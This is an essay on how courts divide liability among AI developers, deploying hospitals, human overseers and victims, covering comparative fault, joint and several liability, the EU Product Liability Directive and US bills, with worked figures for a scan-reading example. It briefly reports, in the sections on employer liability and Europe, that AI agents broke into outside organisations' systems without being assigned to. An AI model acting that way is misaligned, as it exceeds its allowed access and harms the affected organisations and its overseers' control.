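# Threshold and Proportional Liability When Humans and AI Systems Jointly Cause Harm

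## How the law decides who pays when several parties cause one harm

Tort law lets an injured person claim money from those who wrongfully caused the injury. Courts have long had rules for injuries with more than one cause, such as an accident caused jointly by two drivers, or by a manufacturer and a careless user. AI systems now produce similar cases. One company, the developer, builds a system. An organisation such as a hospital or an employer, the deployer, uses it in its own work. A human overseer, usually one of the deployer's employees, has the job of checking the system's output and overriding it if necessary. When the output is wrong and the check fails, several parties have contributed to a single loss.

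A court makes two separate decisions about who pays. It must first apply an entry test, the rule that determines which parties are liable at all. It must then divide the loss among the parties that meet the test. Arguments about AI often confuse the two decisions. A demand that developers "be held liable" can mean that victims should find it easier to win a case against them, or that a developer who loses should have to pay for the entire loss, including other parties' shares. A legal system can grant either demand without granting the other.

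In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI tool to read scans. The tool misses a tumour, and a hospital doctor accepts the reading without looking closely. The patient then skips a follow-up appointment that would probably have revealed the mistake. The patient's loss is $1,000,000, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the hospital, 30% on the tool's developer and 10% on the patient.

### Who is liable at all

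Most claims of this kind are negligence claims. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the person suing must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. The duty depends on the defendant's role. Motorists owe other road users reasonable care, while doctors generally owe patients the stricter standard that prevails in the medical community. The patient would therefore compare the doctor's conduct with what competent doctors do with AI readings, and the developer's with what a reasonable company does before it sells a tool for reading scans, but both standards are too new to be firm.

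Causation requires both that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which in practice usually means that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of injury.

The but-for test is easy to apply to the scan. The doctor would have acted if the tool had flagged the tumour, and treatment would have begun in time if the doctor had looked properly and seen it, so both errors are but-for causes of the loss. The test provides no basis for calling one of them 60% of the cause and the other 30%. A jury reaches those figures by comparing how badly the parties behaved, which is a separate and much less exact judgment.

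The same test can clear an overseer of liability. If the tumour was too faint for any human eye, a careful look would have changed nothing, so the doctor's carelessness did not cause the loss, and the hospital is liable only if it did something else wrong, such as buying a tool it had reason to distrust. The less able a human is to catch an AI system's errors, the harder it is to hold that human liable for missing one. Causation is often hard to prove, since nobody can rerun the case with a more attentive doctor. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that courts already face this problem in ordinary medical malpractice, where a treatment's effect on recovery may be uncertain, and argues that tort law should be adjusted for AI, not replaced. Where strict but-for proof is unavailable, some courts instead use a material contribution test, which a party meets if its conduct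 contributed more than trivially to the harm.

Foreseeability looks like a bigger obstacle for AI, because developers often cannot explain why a system produced a given output. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, distinguishes malfunctions from cases in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. She argues that malfunctions pose little difficulty, since it is highly foreseeable that a scan-reading tool will sometimes misread scans. When a system pursues unintended goals, foreseeability depends largely on how generally a court describes the danger. Hardly anyone could predict the particular failure, but experts have warned about the general type for years, and Lior would have courts ask whether that type was foreseeable. Otherwise, she says, companies could use the unpredictability of their own products to avoid liability altogether. Her approach seems right as a matter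 of incentives, but it leaves open how general a description can be before everything counts as foreseeable.

Besides negligence, a claim can rest on strict liability, which applies no matter how careful the defendant was. Its best-known form covers defective products. The patient would have to show that the developer was a commercial seller of such tools, that this one was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. It would not matter how many tests the developer ran beforehand. According to the Congressional Research Service, one reason courts give for the rule is that a business can often bear or insure against such a loss more easily than an individual customer can. The European Union is extending its strict product liability rules to software.

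The hospital may be liable even if its management did nothing wrong. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. The hospital's 60% in the example therefore mostly reflects the doctor's failure to check. Overseers rarely pay large judgments themselves, so if liability is to make them more careful, it has to work largely through the employer's decisions about training, staffing, time allowed per scan and the choice of tool.

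The entry test can determine how much the patient recovers. Suppose the court decides that the tool was not defective and that the developer took reasonable care. The hospital is then the only defendant left, and if it can pay only $100,000, the patient gets $100,000 under any rule for dividing losses.

### No share for the machine

A juror may well feel that the AI tool itself was to blame, but the law does not let jurors assign it a share of the fault. As Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, an AI system is not a legal person under current American doctrine. It cannot be sued, bear legal fault or compensate anyone. Its share must therefore go to a human or a company, and in the example the percentages for hospital, developer and patient have to add up to 100 without it.

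Air Canada tried to avoid liability for a discount its chatbot had promised a customer by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Some scholars have proposed something like corporate status for AI systems, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a form of "electronic personality" for robots. By 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea, reasoning that harm involving AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". Kim (2023) traces this change in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency* and prefers to call such harm "AI-mediated". In her account, the difficulty is that the causal chain from human conduct to injury involves many people, and talk of autonomous machines makes those people easy to overlook.

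California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability, and can bring evidence that another person or company was at fault. For example, the developer of the scan tool can't defend itself by blaming the tool, but it can argue that the doctor was at fault, and the hospital can argue that the developer was.

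To decide who pays for an AI system's share of a harm, Lior would borrow from employment law and treat the system as a subordinate whose principals are liable for its acts. The principals are the parties best able to influence its behavior through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in a technology's life, the principal tends to be the designer or manufacturer, and later, as use spreads, it is more often the operator. If there are several principals, she would make each liable for the full amount. The analogy is attractive because employer's liability exists partly to protect victims from workers who cannot pay, and an AI system can never pay.

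Her version does drop a limit that protects employers. An employer is not liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic" of their own, but Lior holds that an AI agent has no frolics because its makers built it to perform set functions. That premise is now harder to defend. In 2026, as Nguyen and colleagues mention, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computer systems of outside organisations, which nobody had assigned them to do. Lior's conclusion can still hold without the premise, because someone chose to build and release the agent, but it then rests more on policy than on the analogy with employment.

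### Dividing the loss

Dividing liability is a problem only when the harm is indivisible, meaning a single injury that nobody can split into parts with different causes. Under the older American rule, section 433A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Schachtman Law quotes, courts apportion damages when the harms are distinct or when there is a reasonable basis for working out how much each cause contributed to a single harm. If the hospital's software had leaked the patient's records while a nurse broke the patient's arm, each wrongdoer would pay for its own damage. Courts could not divide the harm from a late tumour diagnosis this way.

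Almost all American states now use comparative fault for indivisible harm. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the court reduces the award by the victim's own percentage. The patient in the example can recover at most $900,000. Under the older doctrine of contributory negligence, any fault by the victim bars the claim, so the patient would get nothing.

Comparative fault determines how much the victim can recover in total, and separate rules determine how much of that total the victim can collect from each defendant. Under several liability, also called proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole recoverable sum from any liable defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the other liable parties, which is known as a right of contribution.

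Nguyen and colleagues give an extreme example in which a victim suffers a $100,000 injury and is 1% at fault, one defendant is 98% at fault, and another, much richer defendant is 1% at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim may recover the full $99,000 from the richer defendant.

Several American laws use a third arrangement that falls between these two. They start from joint and several liability, but if one defendant cannot pay, the court divides the missing amount among the other parties by fault, including a victim who was partly to blame. The Michigan Supreme Court (1994) quoted a model text under which a judge enters a joint and several judgment, records each party's fair share, and later, if a party asks, reallocates any amount that has proved uncollectible. The Minnesota Legislature's *2007 Minnesota Statutes* contained nearly the same words and named "a claimant at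 fault" among those who share the shortfall. In *Gregor v. Clark*, a 1997 Minnesota case, the trial court assigned the whole shortfall to the parties who could pay. A defendant argued that part of it should stay with the other defendants who were not paying. The reviewing court thought the statute's meaning clear.

Under Michigan's *MCL 600.6304*, how defendants share liability in a suit that includes a medical malpractice claim depends on whether the patient was at fault. If the patient was blameless, every defendant is jointly and severally liable. If the patient was partly at fault, the court reallocates any share that cannot be collected. The statute applies this to all defendants in the suit, whether or not they are health-care providers. Read literally, that would include the developer of an AI tool sued along with the hospital.

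Powers and Green drafted the Restatement (Third) on apportionment for the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes systematic summaries of American law. They set out five parallel tracks instead of a single rule. Besides the three just described, one track depends on a threshold percentage of responsibility and another on the type of damages. The need for five tracks suggests that there is little agreement on which rule to use.

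### The scan example in figures

The table shows who bears the patient's $1,000,000 loss, first when every party can pay and then when the hospital can pay only $100,000.

| Who can pay | Rule | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Several | $600,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Everyone | Joint and several, after contribution | $600,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 |
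| Hospital has only $100,000 | Several | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Hospital has only $100,000 | Joint and several | $100,000 | $800,000 | $900,000 |
| Hospital has only $100,000 | Joint and several, with reallocation | $100,000 | $675,000 | $775,000 |

When every defendant can pay, each ends up paying its own share under either of the two main rules. Under joint and several liability, the patient might collect all $900,000 from the developer, but the developer would then recover $600,000 from the hospital. Much of the disagreement over that rule is therefore about defendants who are insolvent or whom the victim cannot reach for some other reason.

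Even when all parties are solvent, the two rules still differ in who bears the cost and risk of further litigation. Under joint and several liability, the patient can sue the developer alone, recover the full amount, and leave the developer to seek the hospital's share. Under several liability, a patient who wins against the developer alone gets $300,000 and needs a second successful claim to get the rest. FindLaw makes the same distinction, noting that a plaintiff who wins against only one of many defendants can still recover in full when liability is joint and several.

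The rules give different results when the hospital can't pay its full share. It owed $600,000 and has paid $100,000, leaving a shortfall of $500,000. The patient bears that loss under several liability, while joint and several liability shifts it to the developer, who has a right of contribution against the hospital but can't collect. Reallocation divides the loss in proportion to the developer's and patient's fault, 30 to 10, so the developer bears $375,000 and the patient $125,000. Arizona shifted this kind of loss to plaintiffs when it abolished joint and several liability for most cases from the start of 1988. Myers wrote in *Tort "Reform" in Arizona* that the old system had made solvent defendants pay for insolvent ones "however minimally at fault", but she considered the results of shifting that burden to the plaintiff comparably unjust.

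None of these rules inherently favors or disfavors AI developers. If the developer is a start-up that has since gone out of business and the hospital is solvent, the patient now gets $600,000 under several liability and $900,000 under joint and several liability, because the hospital must also pay the developer's share. With reallocation, the patient gets about $857,000.

Developers and deployers can also agree between themselves who pays. Nguyen and colleagues observe that both are usually corporations, which can decide how to share the cost of a malfunction by contract in advance or negotiate it afterwards. A hospital's purchase agreement might require the hospital to reimburse the developer for any judgment, or the developer to reimburse the hospital. Such a promise helps only to the extent that the company that made it can pay, so it does little about the gap in the lower half of the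 table.

### Threshold and proportional rules

A rule is proportional if what a party owes rises gradually with its share of the fault. Several liability is purely proportional. In the example, each percentage point of fault adds $10,000 to what the developer owes on the $1,000,000 loss, whether it is the first point or the thirtieth.

Under a threshold rule, a party's liability changes abruptly when its share of fault crosses a set level. If the patient's fault stays at 10% and the hospital's funds at $100,000, a developer subject to joint and several liability owes nothing at 0% fault but pays $800,000 at 1%. It then pays the same amount until its share passes 80%. Nguyen and colleagues call such a jump a liability cliff, and they place the cliff for joint and several liability just above 0%. Other versions of the rule place it at 50% or 51%, so that only a defendant with about half the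 fault or more can owe the whole amount.

Entry tests, such as the but-for test and the material contribution test, are also thresholds. A developer whose conduct falls just short of meeting them pays nothing. A proportional rule of division keeps this threshold but reduces what a party owes after crossing it. A developer with 1% of the fault owes $10,000, where it might otherwise have owed $800,000.

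Under several liability, if a jury misjudges the developer's percentage of fault by five points in a case with $1 million in damages, the developer's payment changes by $50,000. Under a threshold rule, the same error usually has no effect on the payment, but occasionally it pushes the percentage across the threshold and shifts nearly all of the damages.

### Liability in place of new rules

These questions were fairly technical until the autumn of 2026, when senior American officials began to present liability as the main safeguard against dangerous AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He also said that month that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies. Pringle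 (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports this remark and President Trump's statement that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. David Sacks, the White House's former lead adviser on AI, wanted product liability to discipline the industry instead of a system of government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

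The policy has wavered since. On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers that they must report incidents and remedy the harm. On 12 November its officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report incidents more freely. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) describes this as a turnaround. The advice concerned action by regulators, not private suits such as a patient's claim against a hospital and a developer.

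Bessent's formula fits either rule of division, since creators could be "liable" for 30% of a loss or for all of it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who owes damages when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful developers must be, and noted that both the developer and the user shape what a model does. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to any harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, as saying that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

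The proposals before Congress mostly concern whether a developer is liable at all. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even when they took reasonable care. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026) identified this old choice between negligence and strict liability as a core dispute, and added that courts can divide responsibility among several companies.

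In June 2026, in one of the few rulings to touch on human checking, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected that defence and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business, Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability*. Those users were ordinary members of the public with no duty to anyone. Because a hospital doctor has both the duty and the training to check, a developer has a stronger argument that the doctor should have caught the error. American courts have not yet said how much stronger. On 2 December 2026, Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still saw essential gaps in the law on AI agents, especially concerning model developers.

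## The case for making each contributor liable for the whole loss

Under joint and several liability, the patient in the scan example can collect $900,000 from the developer, even though the jury assigned it only 30% of the fault. Critics say this makes one company pay for another's mistake. Defenders reply that the developer itself caused the loss it is paying for, and that if the hospital has no money, a wrongdoer should bear the shortfall rather than the victim.

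### Each wrongdoer caused the whole harm

Richard Wright, a law professor at Chicago-Kent College of Law, has argued since the 1980s that each contributor should be liable for the whole loss. Wright (1988), in *Allocating Liability Among Multiple Responsible Causes*, offered a "principled defense" of this rule. He later helped a group of law professors make the case for it to the US Supreme Court, which had to decide whether a railway whose negligence had contributed to its workers' injuries should pay for all of the harm or only part. Rothstein, Wright and Miltenberg (2002), in *Brief of Amici Curiae of American Law Professors in Support of Respondents*, argued that the railway should pay for all of it.

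Rothstein and colleagues argue that if a death would not have happened without a driver's negligence, that driver caused the whole death. The same is true of a second negligent driver in the same crash. They think calling either driver the cause of 50% of the death makes as much sense as calling someone 50% pregnant. In their view, percentages apply only when a court compares the wrongdoers with each other. They would therefore use percentages to decide what wrongdoers owe each other, but not to reduce what any of them owes the victim.

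In the scan case, the tool's error and the doctor's error were both but-for causes of the illness, so on this view each caused the whole $1,000,000 loss. The illness cannot be divided into a 30% that only the developer caused and a remainder that only the hospital caused.

The professors test the share rule with extreme cases. If a hundred people independently shoot the same victim, and each bullet would have killed, the rule makes each shooter owe 1% of the damages. Or suppose four people each carelessly put a drop of poison in a cup of coffee, and three drops are enough to kill. If only three people had done this, each drop would have been a but-for cause of the death, and each person would have been fully responsible. Rothstein and colleagues see no reason why a fourth drop should cut each person's liability to a quarter of the damages. They call this a "tortfest", in which each wrongdoer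 owes less as the number of wrongdoers grows, although nobody has behaved better.

This is a practical worry because AI products often pass through several companies. Suppose a third company was also careless when it connected the scan tool to the hospital's records. The jury assigns it 20% of the fault and reduces the other shares proportionally. Under several liability, the developer now owes $240,000 instead of $300,000, though its tool is the same. If the third company is bankrupt, the patient collects $720,000 from the hospital and the developer, which is $180,000 less than the two would have paid if the third company had not been careless.

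Under this rule, a defendant still does not pay for a separate injury it had no part in, or for one too remotely connected to its conduct. Under the Restatement (Third), a court splits damages by cause only if it can tie separate injuries to separate parties, and normally the defendant has to prove the split. One late diagnosis is a single injury, so the court would not split the damages by cause even if it had a reliable measure of how strongly the tool had influenced the doctor.

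The causal argument is a sound reply to the complaint that joint and several liability makes defendants pay for harm they did not cause. But the patient who skipped the follow-up appointment was also a but-for cause of the whole loss. If causing all of a loss meant being liable for all of it, the patient would recover nothing, as under the old contributory negligence rule. Courts now reduce the patient's claim by the patient's percentage share of fault, and a developer can reasonably ask why its debt should not be reduced in the same way. Rothstein and colleagues accept part of this point and speak favorably of reallocation, under which a victim who was at fault bears part of any amount that cannot be collected.

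Someone could also agree that the developer caused the whole loss and still think that each party should pay in proportion to its blame. Causation makes full liability defensible, but the rule's defenders need their arguments about insolvency and evidence to show that it is better than partial liability.

### Who should cover an unpaid share

When a wrongdoer can't pay, the loss falls on either the victim or the other wrongdoers. According to *Drifting Towards Proportionate Liability*, supporters of joint liability think it ethically wrong for an innocent person to bear any of the loss while several solvent wrongdoers are provably responsible for it. Even a developer with 1% of the fault has done something wrong, but under several liability the blameless patient loses whatever the hospital fails to pay.

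Companies can also do more than patients to guard against the risk that a contributor will be unable to pay. A developer chooses which hospitals to supply and can require them to carry insurance, while a patient rarely knows which company made the software. If the developer must cover an insolvent hospital's share, it has a reason to choose its customers carefully, although the effect of insolvency on precautions is more complicated than that.

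Even when every wrongdoer can pay, several liability leaves the victim to find each one, prove the case against it and collect the money. Rothstein and colleagues point out that a solvent defendant can usually bear the expense and delay more easily than the victim can.

With AI, much of this work is finding out whose error mattered. The developer has the test results and knows what changed between versions of the tool, and the hospital may have logs showing how long the doctor spent on the scan, but the patient has none of this information. The developer and the hospital can agree in their contract to keep such records and share them after an accident, and they have a strong incentive to do so if either might have to pay the full amount. Although the hospital may understand the model's inner workings no better than the patient does, a dispute between the hospital and the developer brings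 together the parties with most of the evidence.

States that gave up joint and several liability often kept it for certain kinds of cases. In 2002, Rothstein and colleagues counted 16 states with pure several liability, subject to exceptions, and 15 jurisdictions that had retained the pure joint rule, though those counts are now old. New Mexico, Washington and Hawaii kept joint liability for product claims. If a court there treats an AI tool as a product, that could change how much the developer pays as well as what the patient has to prove. Nearly every state also kept joint liability for defendants who negligently fail to protect someone from another person's intentional attack. A developer whose careless safeguards let a criminal use its agent could fall under that exception.

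### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has made joint and several liability the rule for companies that supply defective products. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and imposes strict liability. It treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

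The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A recent correction changed the date from 9 December, according to the law firm Reed Smith's guide, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Earlier products stay under the 1985 law. An older AI tool can still come under the new rules if it is substantially modified, including through its own continuous learning, because the modification makes it a new product.

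Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of non-professional data. Neither purely financial loss nor discrimination qualifies, so a person whom an AI system wrongly rejects for a loan has no claim. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it does not treat information as a product. A scan tool that misses a tumour looks like malfunctioning software, but the developer of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice might argue that the advice was merely information.

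Article 12 makes liability joint and several, so if two or more "economic operators" are liable under the Directive for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from any of them. The term covers manufacturers of products and components, providers of related digital services, importers and certain other businesses in the supply chain. If one company builds a defective AI model and another puts it into a scan reader, making the reader defective, an injured patient can collect the full amount from either company. Under Article 14, the company that pays can seek repayment from the other, on terms set by national law.

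A product manufacturer may agree by contract not to seek repayment from a software supplier that was a micro or small enterprise when its component came onto the market. Large AI developers do not qualify for this waiver. If the component proves defective, the victim can still sue the small supplier, but a manufacturer that compensates the victim cannot recover the money from that supplier. Lawmakers wanted to encourage innovation by small firms, but the waiver weakens the usual assurance that contribution will eventually return the cost to the company that made the mistake.

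Under Article 13 of the Directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. The Directive's example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw. A court may reduce or cancel the manufacturer's liability if the victim was at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update.

### A defective tool and a careless doctor

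Suppose the scan tool goes on sale in an EU country in January 2027 and the patient loses €1,000,000. The patient sues the developer and must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. If the developer withholds evidence the court ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient needs to show only that a defect, or its role in the injury, was likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

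A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its design, instructions and foreseeable use. Missing one tumour does not make a tool defective, since no scan reader catches everything. A developer could argue that the public expects less of a tool sold as an aid to doctors than of one that works alone. Human oversight would then weigh against finding a defect, before any question of dividing the loss arose. But a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse through a lack of concentration. A label telling doctors to verify every result would do little to protect a developer that knew busy doctors often didn't.

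Under Article 13 the doctor is a third party, so once the court finds a defect that caused the injury, the doctor's carelessness does not reduce what the developer owes. The court may reduce the award for the missed appointment, because that was the patient's own fault. The Directive has no formula for the reduction, but a 10% reduction, for example, would leave the developer owing €900,000.

The Directive protects a developer from an overseer's mistakes mainly when the overseer is also the victim. For example, someone who uses a diagnostic app at home and carelessly accepts an absurd answer may recover less, or nothing.

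Using the tool does not in itself make the hospital an economic operator. The hospital becomes a manufacturer if it builds a tool for its own use, presents one under its own name, or substantially modifies one outside the original maker's control and puts it into service. Otherwise the patient's claim against the hospital depends on national law, usually negligence law. National law also determines whether the hospital and the developer are jointly liable to the patient, because Article 12 covers only economic operators. It also governs how courts calculate damages and whether they compensate pain and suffering.

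National law determines whether the developer can recover part of the €900,000 from the hospital, which is the most important point for human oversight. A court that used the jury's percentages from the American example would award the developer €600,000. To do that, it would have to compare a careless doctor with a company that may not have been careless, since the company's liability rests on a defect rather than fault. If national courts are reluctant to make that comparison, the hospital pays nothing for a failed check when the patient sues only the developer.

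Conversely, if the hospital or its insurer compensates the patient first and takes over the patient's rights under national law or by contract, it can sue the developer under the Directive.

### Unfinished business in Europe

Governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) as finished. Twelve had draft legislation, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along and expecting to adopt it in the autumn. Another seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but not published a draft. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

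Member states generally may not make the rules stricter or looser, but the Directive leaves them some choices. It normally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers that defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. That difference could decide a case about an AI failure that no existing test would have revealed. Finnish and Swedish drafts may also make it easier for claimants to obtain the Directive's presumptions about defects and causation, and courts may have to decide whether it permits that.

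No comparable law helps the patient sue the hospital. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The issue returned after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside organisations' systems during testing. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, had pointed to gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, repeatedly said in October that the existing AI Act was enough to address the risks from autonomous agents. That act lets regulators demand information from companies and fine them, but fines do not compensate victims. A European patient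 will therefore often find it easier to sue the developer than the hospital, even when the doctor was mostly to blame.

### Two bills in Congress

In the United States, two bipartisan bills would reach both makers and users of AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one of them, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025 to let victims sue AI companies under federal product liability law (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). The committee's one-page summary lists the grounds for suing a developer: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and an unreasonably dangerous or defective product. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it.

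If a doctor accepts a wrong reading without looking closely, the patient would still need state negligence law to sue the hospital, and that law would largely remain in place. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, deployers that modified or misused a system could ask the court to dismiss them if the developer was available and solvent. This resembles the insolvency argument for joint liability, since the deployer remains as a backup when the victim cannot collect from the developer. But it is an odd way to encourage care, because a deployer that deliberately misused a system could be dismissed because the developer can pay.

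Congress has taken little visible action on the bill. Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, but in mid-2026 Policy Soup's *AI LEAD Act* still listed the bill as before the Judiciary Committee.

The newer bill, Hawley's and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to create criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute either.

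The bill thus holds developers to a stricter standard than operators. An employee who fails to notice what an agent is doing lacks the knowledge required for operator liability, so the developer might be the only party liable under the bill. Both could be liable for the same attack if the operator knew of the danger and the developer had neglected its safeguards.

The senators had introduced the bill by 1 October (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Its prospects are uncertain because Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Neither bill has become law, and an attempt to add joint liability to Colorado's AI law failed.

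### The slightly faulty defendant with money

The main objection to joint and several liability is that a rich defendant with little fault may have to pay for a poor one with much more. NAMIC, an American insurers' association, makes this complaint in *Joint and several liability*, calling the rule "neither fair nor rational" because payment does not follow the degree of fault. Insurers have an interest in smaller payouts, but the objection is serious. A large AI developer could become the usual target of lawsuits whenever a small clinic misused its product.

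Defenders first point to wrongdoers' right to claim contribution from one another. Ontario's Negligence Act, which the Law Commission of Ontario quotes, makes wrongdoers jointly and severally liable to the victim but requires them to reimburse one another according to fault. In the example from Nguyen and colleagues, the rich defendant with 1% of the fault might pay the victim $99,000, but could then claim $98,000 from the defendant with 98%. If that defendant has the money, the rich one ends up paying only its own $1,000, though it has to bring a second claim.

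Contribution fails when the other defendant is insolvent, which is the case critics have in mind. Reallocation offers some relief, but how much depends heavily on whether the victim was at fault. Suppose the loss is $1 million, the hospital has 89% of the fault, the developer 1% and the patient 10%, and the hospital can pay only $100,000. Under ordinary joint and several liability, the developer pays $800,000. With reallocation, it pays about $82,000. The patient, who has ten times the developer's fault, absorbs most of the shortfall and receives about $182,000.

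If the patient did nothing wrong and the hospital has 99% of the fault, reallocation changes nothing, because only the developer is left to cover the shortfall. The developer pays $900,000 for 1% of the fault. A stricter threshold for liability would not necessarily excuse the developer either. Rothstein and colleagues cite a draft of the Restatement (Third) that would excuse a trivial contribution only if the injury would have happened without it, and this injury would not have happened without the tool's error.

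Nguyen and colleagues would limit how often this happens by making joint liability an exception for generative AI instead of restoring it for every kind of accident. Where that exception applies, a defender of joint liability still has to accept the developer's $900,000 bill. Under several liability, the developer would pay $10,000 and the patient, who was not at fault, would be left $890,000 short.

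## The case for limiting each contributor to its own share

Anyone who prefers several liability has to defend that $890,000 shortfall. Proponents usually argue that the developer should owe damages only in proportion to its small wrong, and that it did not make the hospital insolvent. To protect patients when a hospital cannot pay, a state can require hospitals to carry insurance or compensate the patients from public funds. Either remedy avoids making a company with 1% of the fault pay almost all the damages.

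### Control, size and price

The developer of the scan tool controls its design, testing and instructions, but not how many scans a doctor must read in an hour or whether the doctor looks at them properly. Under several liability, each company pays for decisions it could have made differently. Business and insurance groups make a version of this argument in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. They object to making manufacturers the insurers of every injury that a reckless customer causes with their products.

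Control is rarely divided neatly between the developer and the doctor. A tool that displays its answer before the doctor has looked at the scan, or lets the doctor accept it with one click, affects how well the doctor checks. Several liability can account for this if the jury notices the effect and assigns the developer a larger share of the fault.

Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* describes a case, *Sills v. City of Los Angeles*, that shows why people object to making small contributors pay for large ones. A driver high on drugs sped through a stop sign and hit another car, leaving a passenger with permanent brain damage. The passenger also sued the city because it had not trimmed bushes that blocked the driver's view. The jury awarded $2,160,000 and assigned the city 22% of the fault, a share worth about $475,000. The driver had no money, so the city paid the full award.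 In 1986 California's voters changed the rule. A defendant there can still owe all of the economic damages, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

The remaining argument is that several liability makes insurance claims easier to predict. Suppose a developer expects ten claims a year, each for a $1,000,000 loss to a blameless patient, and juries give it 30% of the fault on average. Under several liability, its insurer should expect to pay $3 million a year. Under joint and several liability, if the hospitals in two of the ten cases have no money, the figure rises to $4.4 million. To predict that number, the insurer has to know something about the finances of every hospital that uses the tool. Under several liability it doesn't, though it still has to guess the percentages, which juries set only after the accident and may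 not set reliably.

### How American states moved away from the joint rule

According to Kennedys, every American state once applied joint and several liability. Cohen and Grabiak (1987) reported for the Congressional Research Service that about half the states had recently modified or eliminated it as of April 1987. Business groups kept pressing the rest to do the same. The American Tort Reform Association (2011) told Pennsylvania's legislators that full joint liability made their state an "outlier" and that changing it would attract employers. Pennsylvania has since changed its rule.

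Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a survey the law firm last updated in June 2026, lists only seven states that keep the pure joint rule, including Alabama, Massachusetts and Virginia. Fourteen have pure several liability, among them Florida, Georgia, Michigan and Tennessee, and the other 29 have some mixture. The firm describes the mixed states as those where a defendant owes the whole award only above a set percentage of fault, but it includes California, whose rule depends on the type of damages. The survey is therefore more reliable on how many states have left the pure joint rule (43) than on what they adopted instead.

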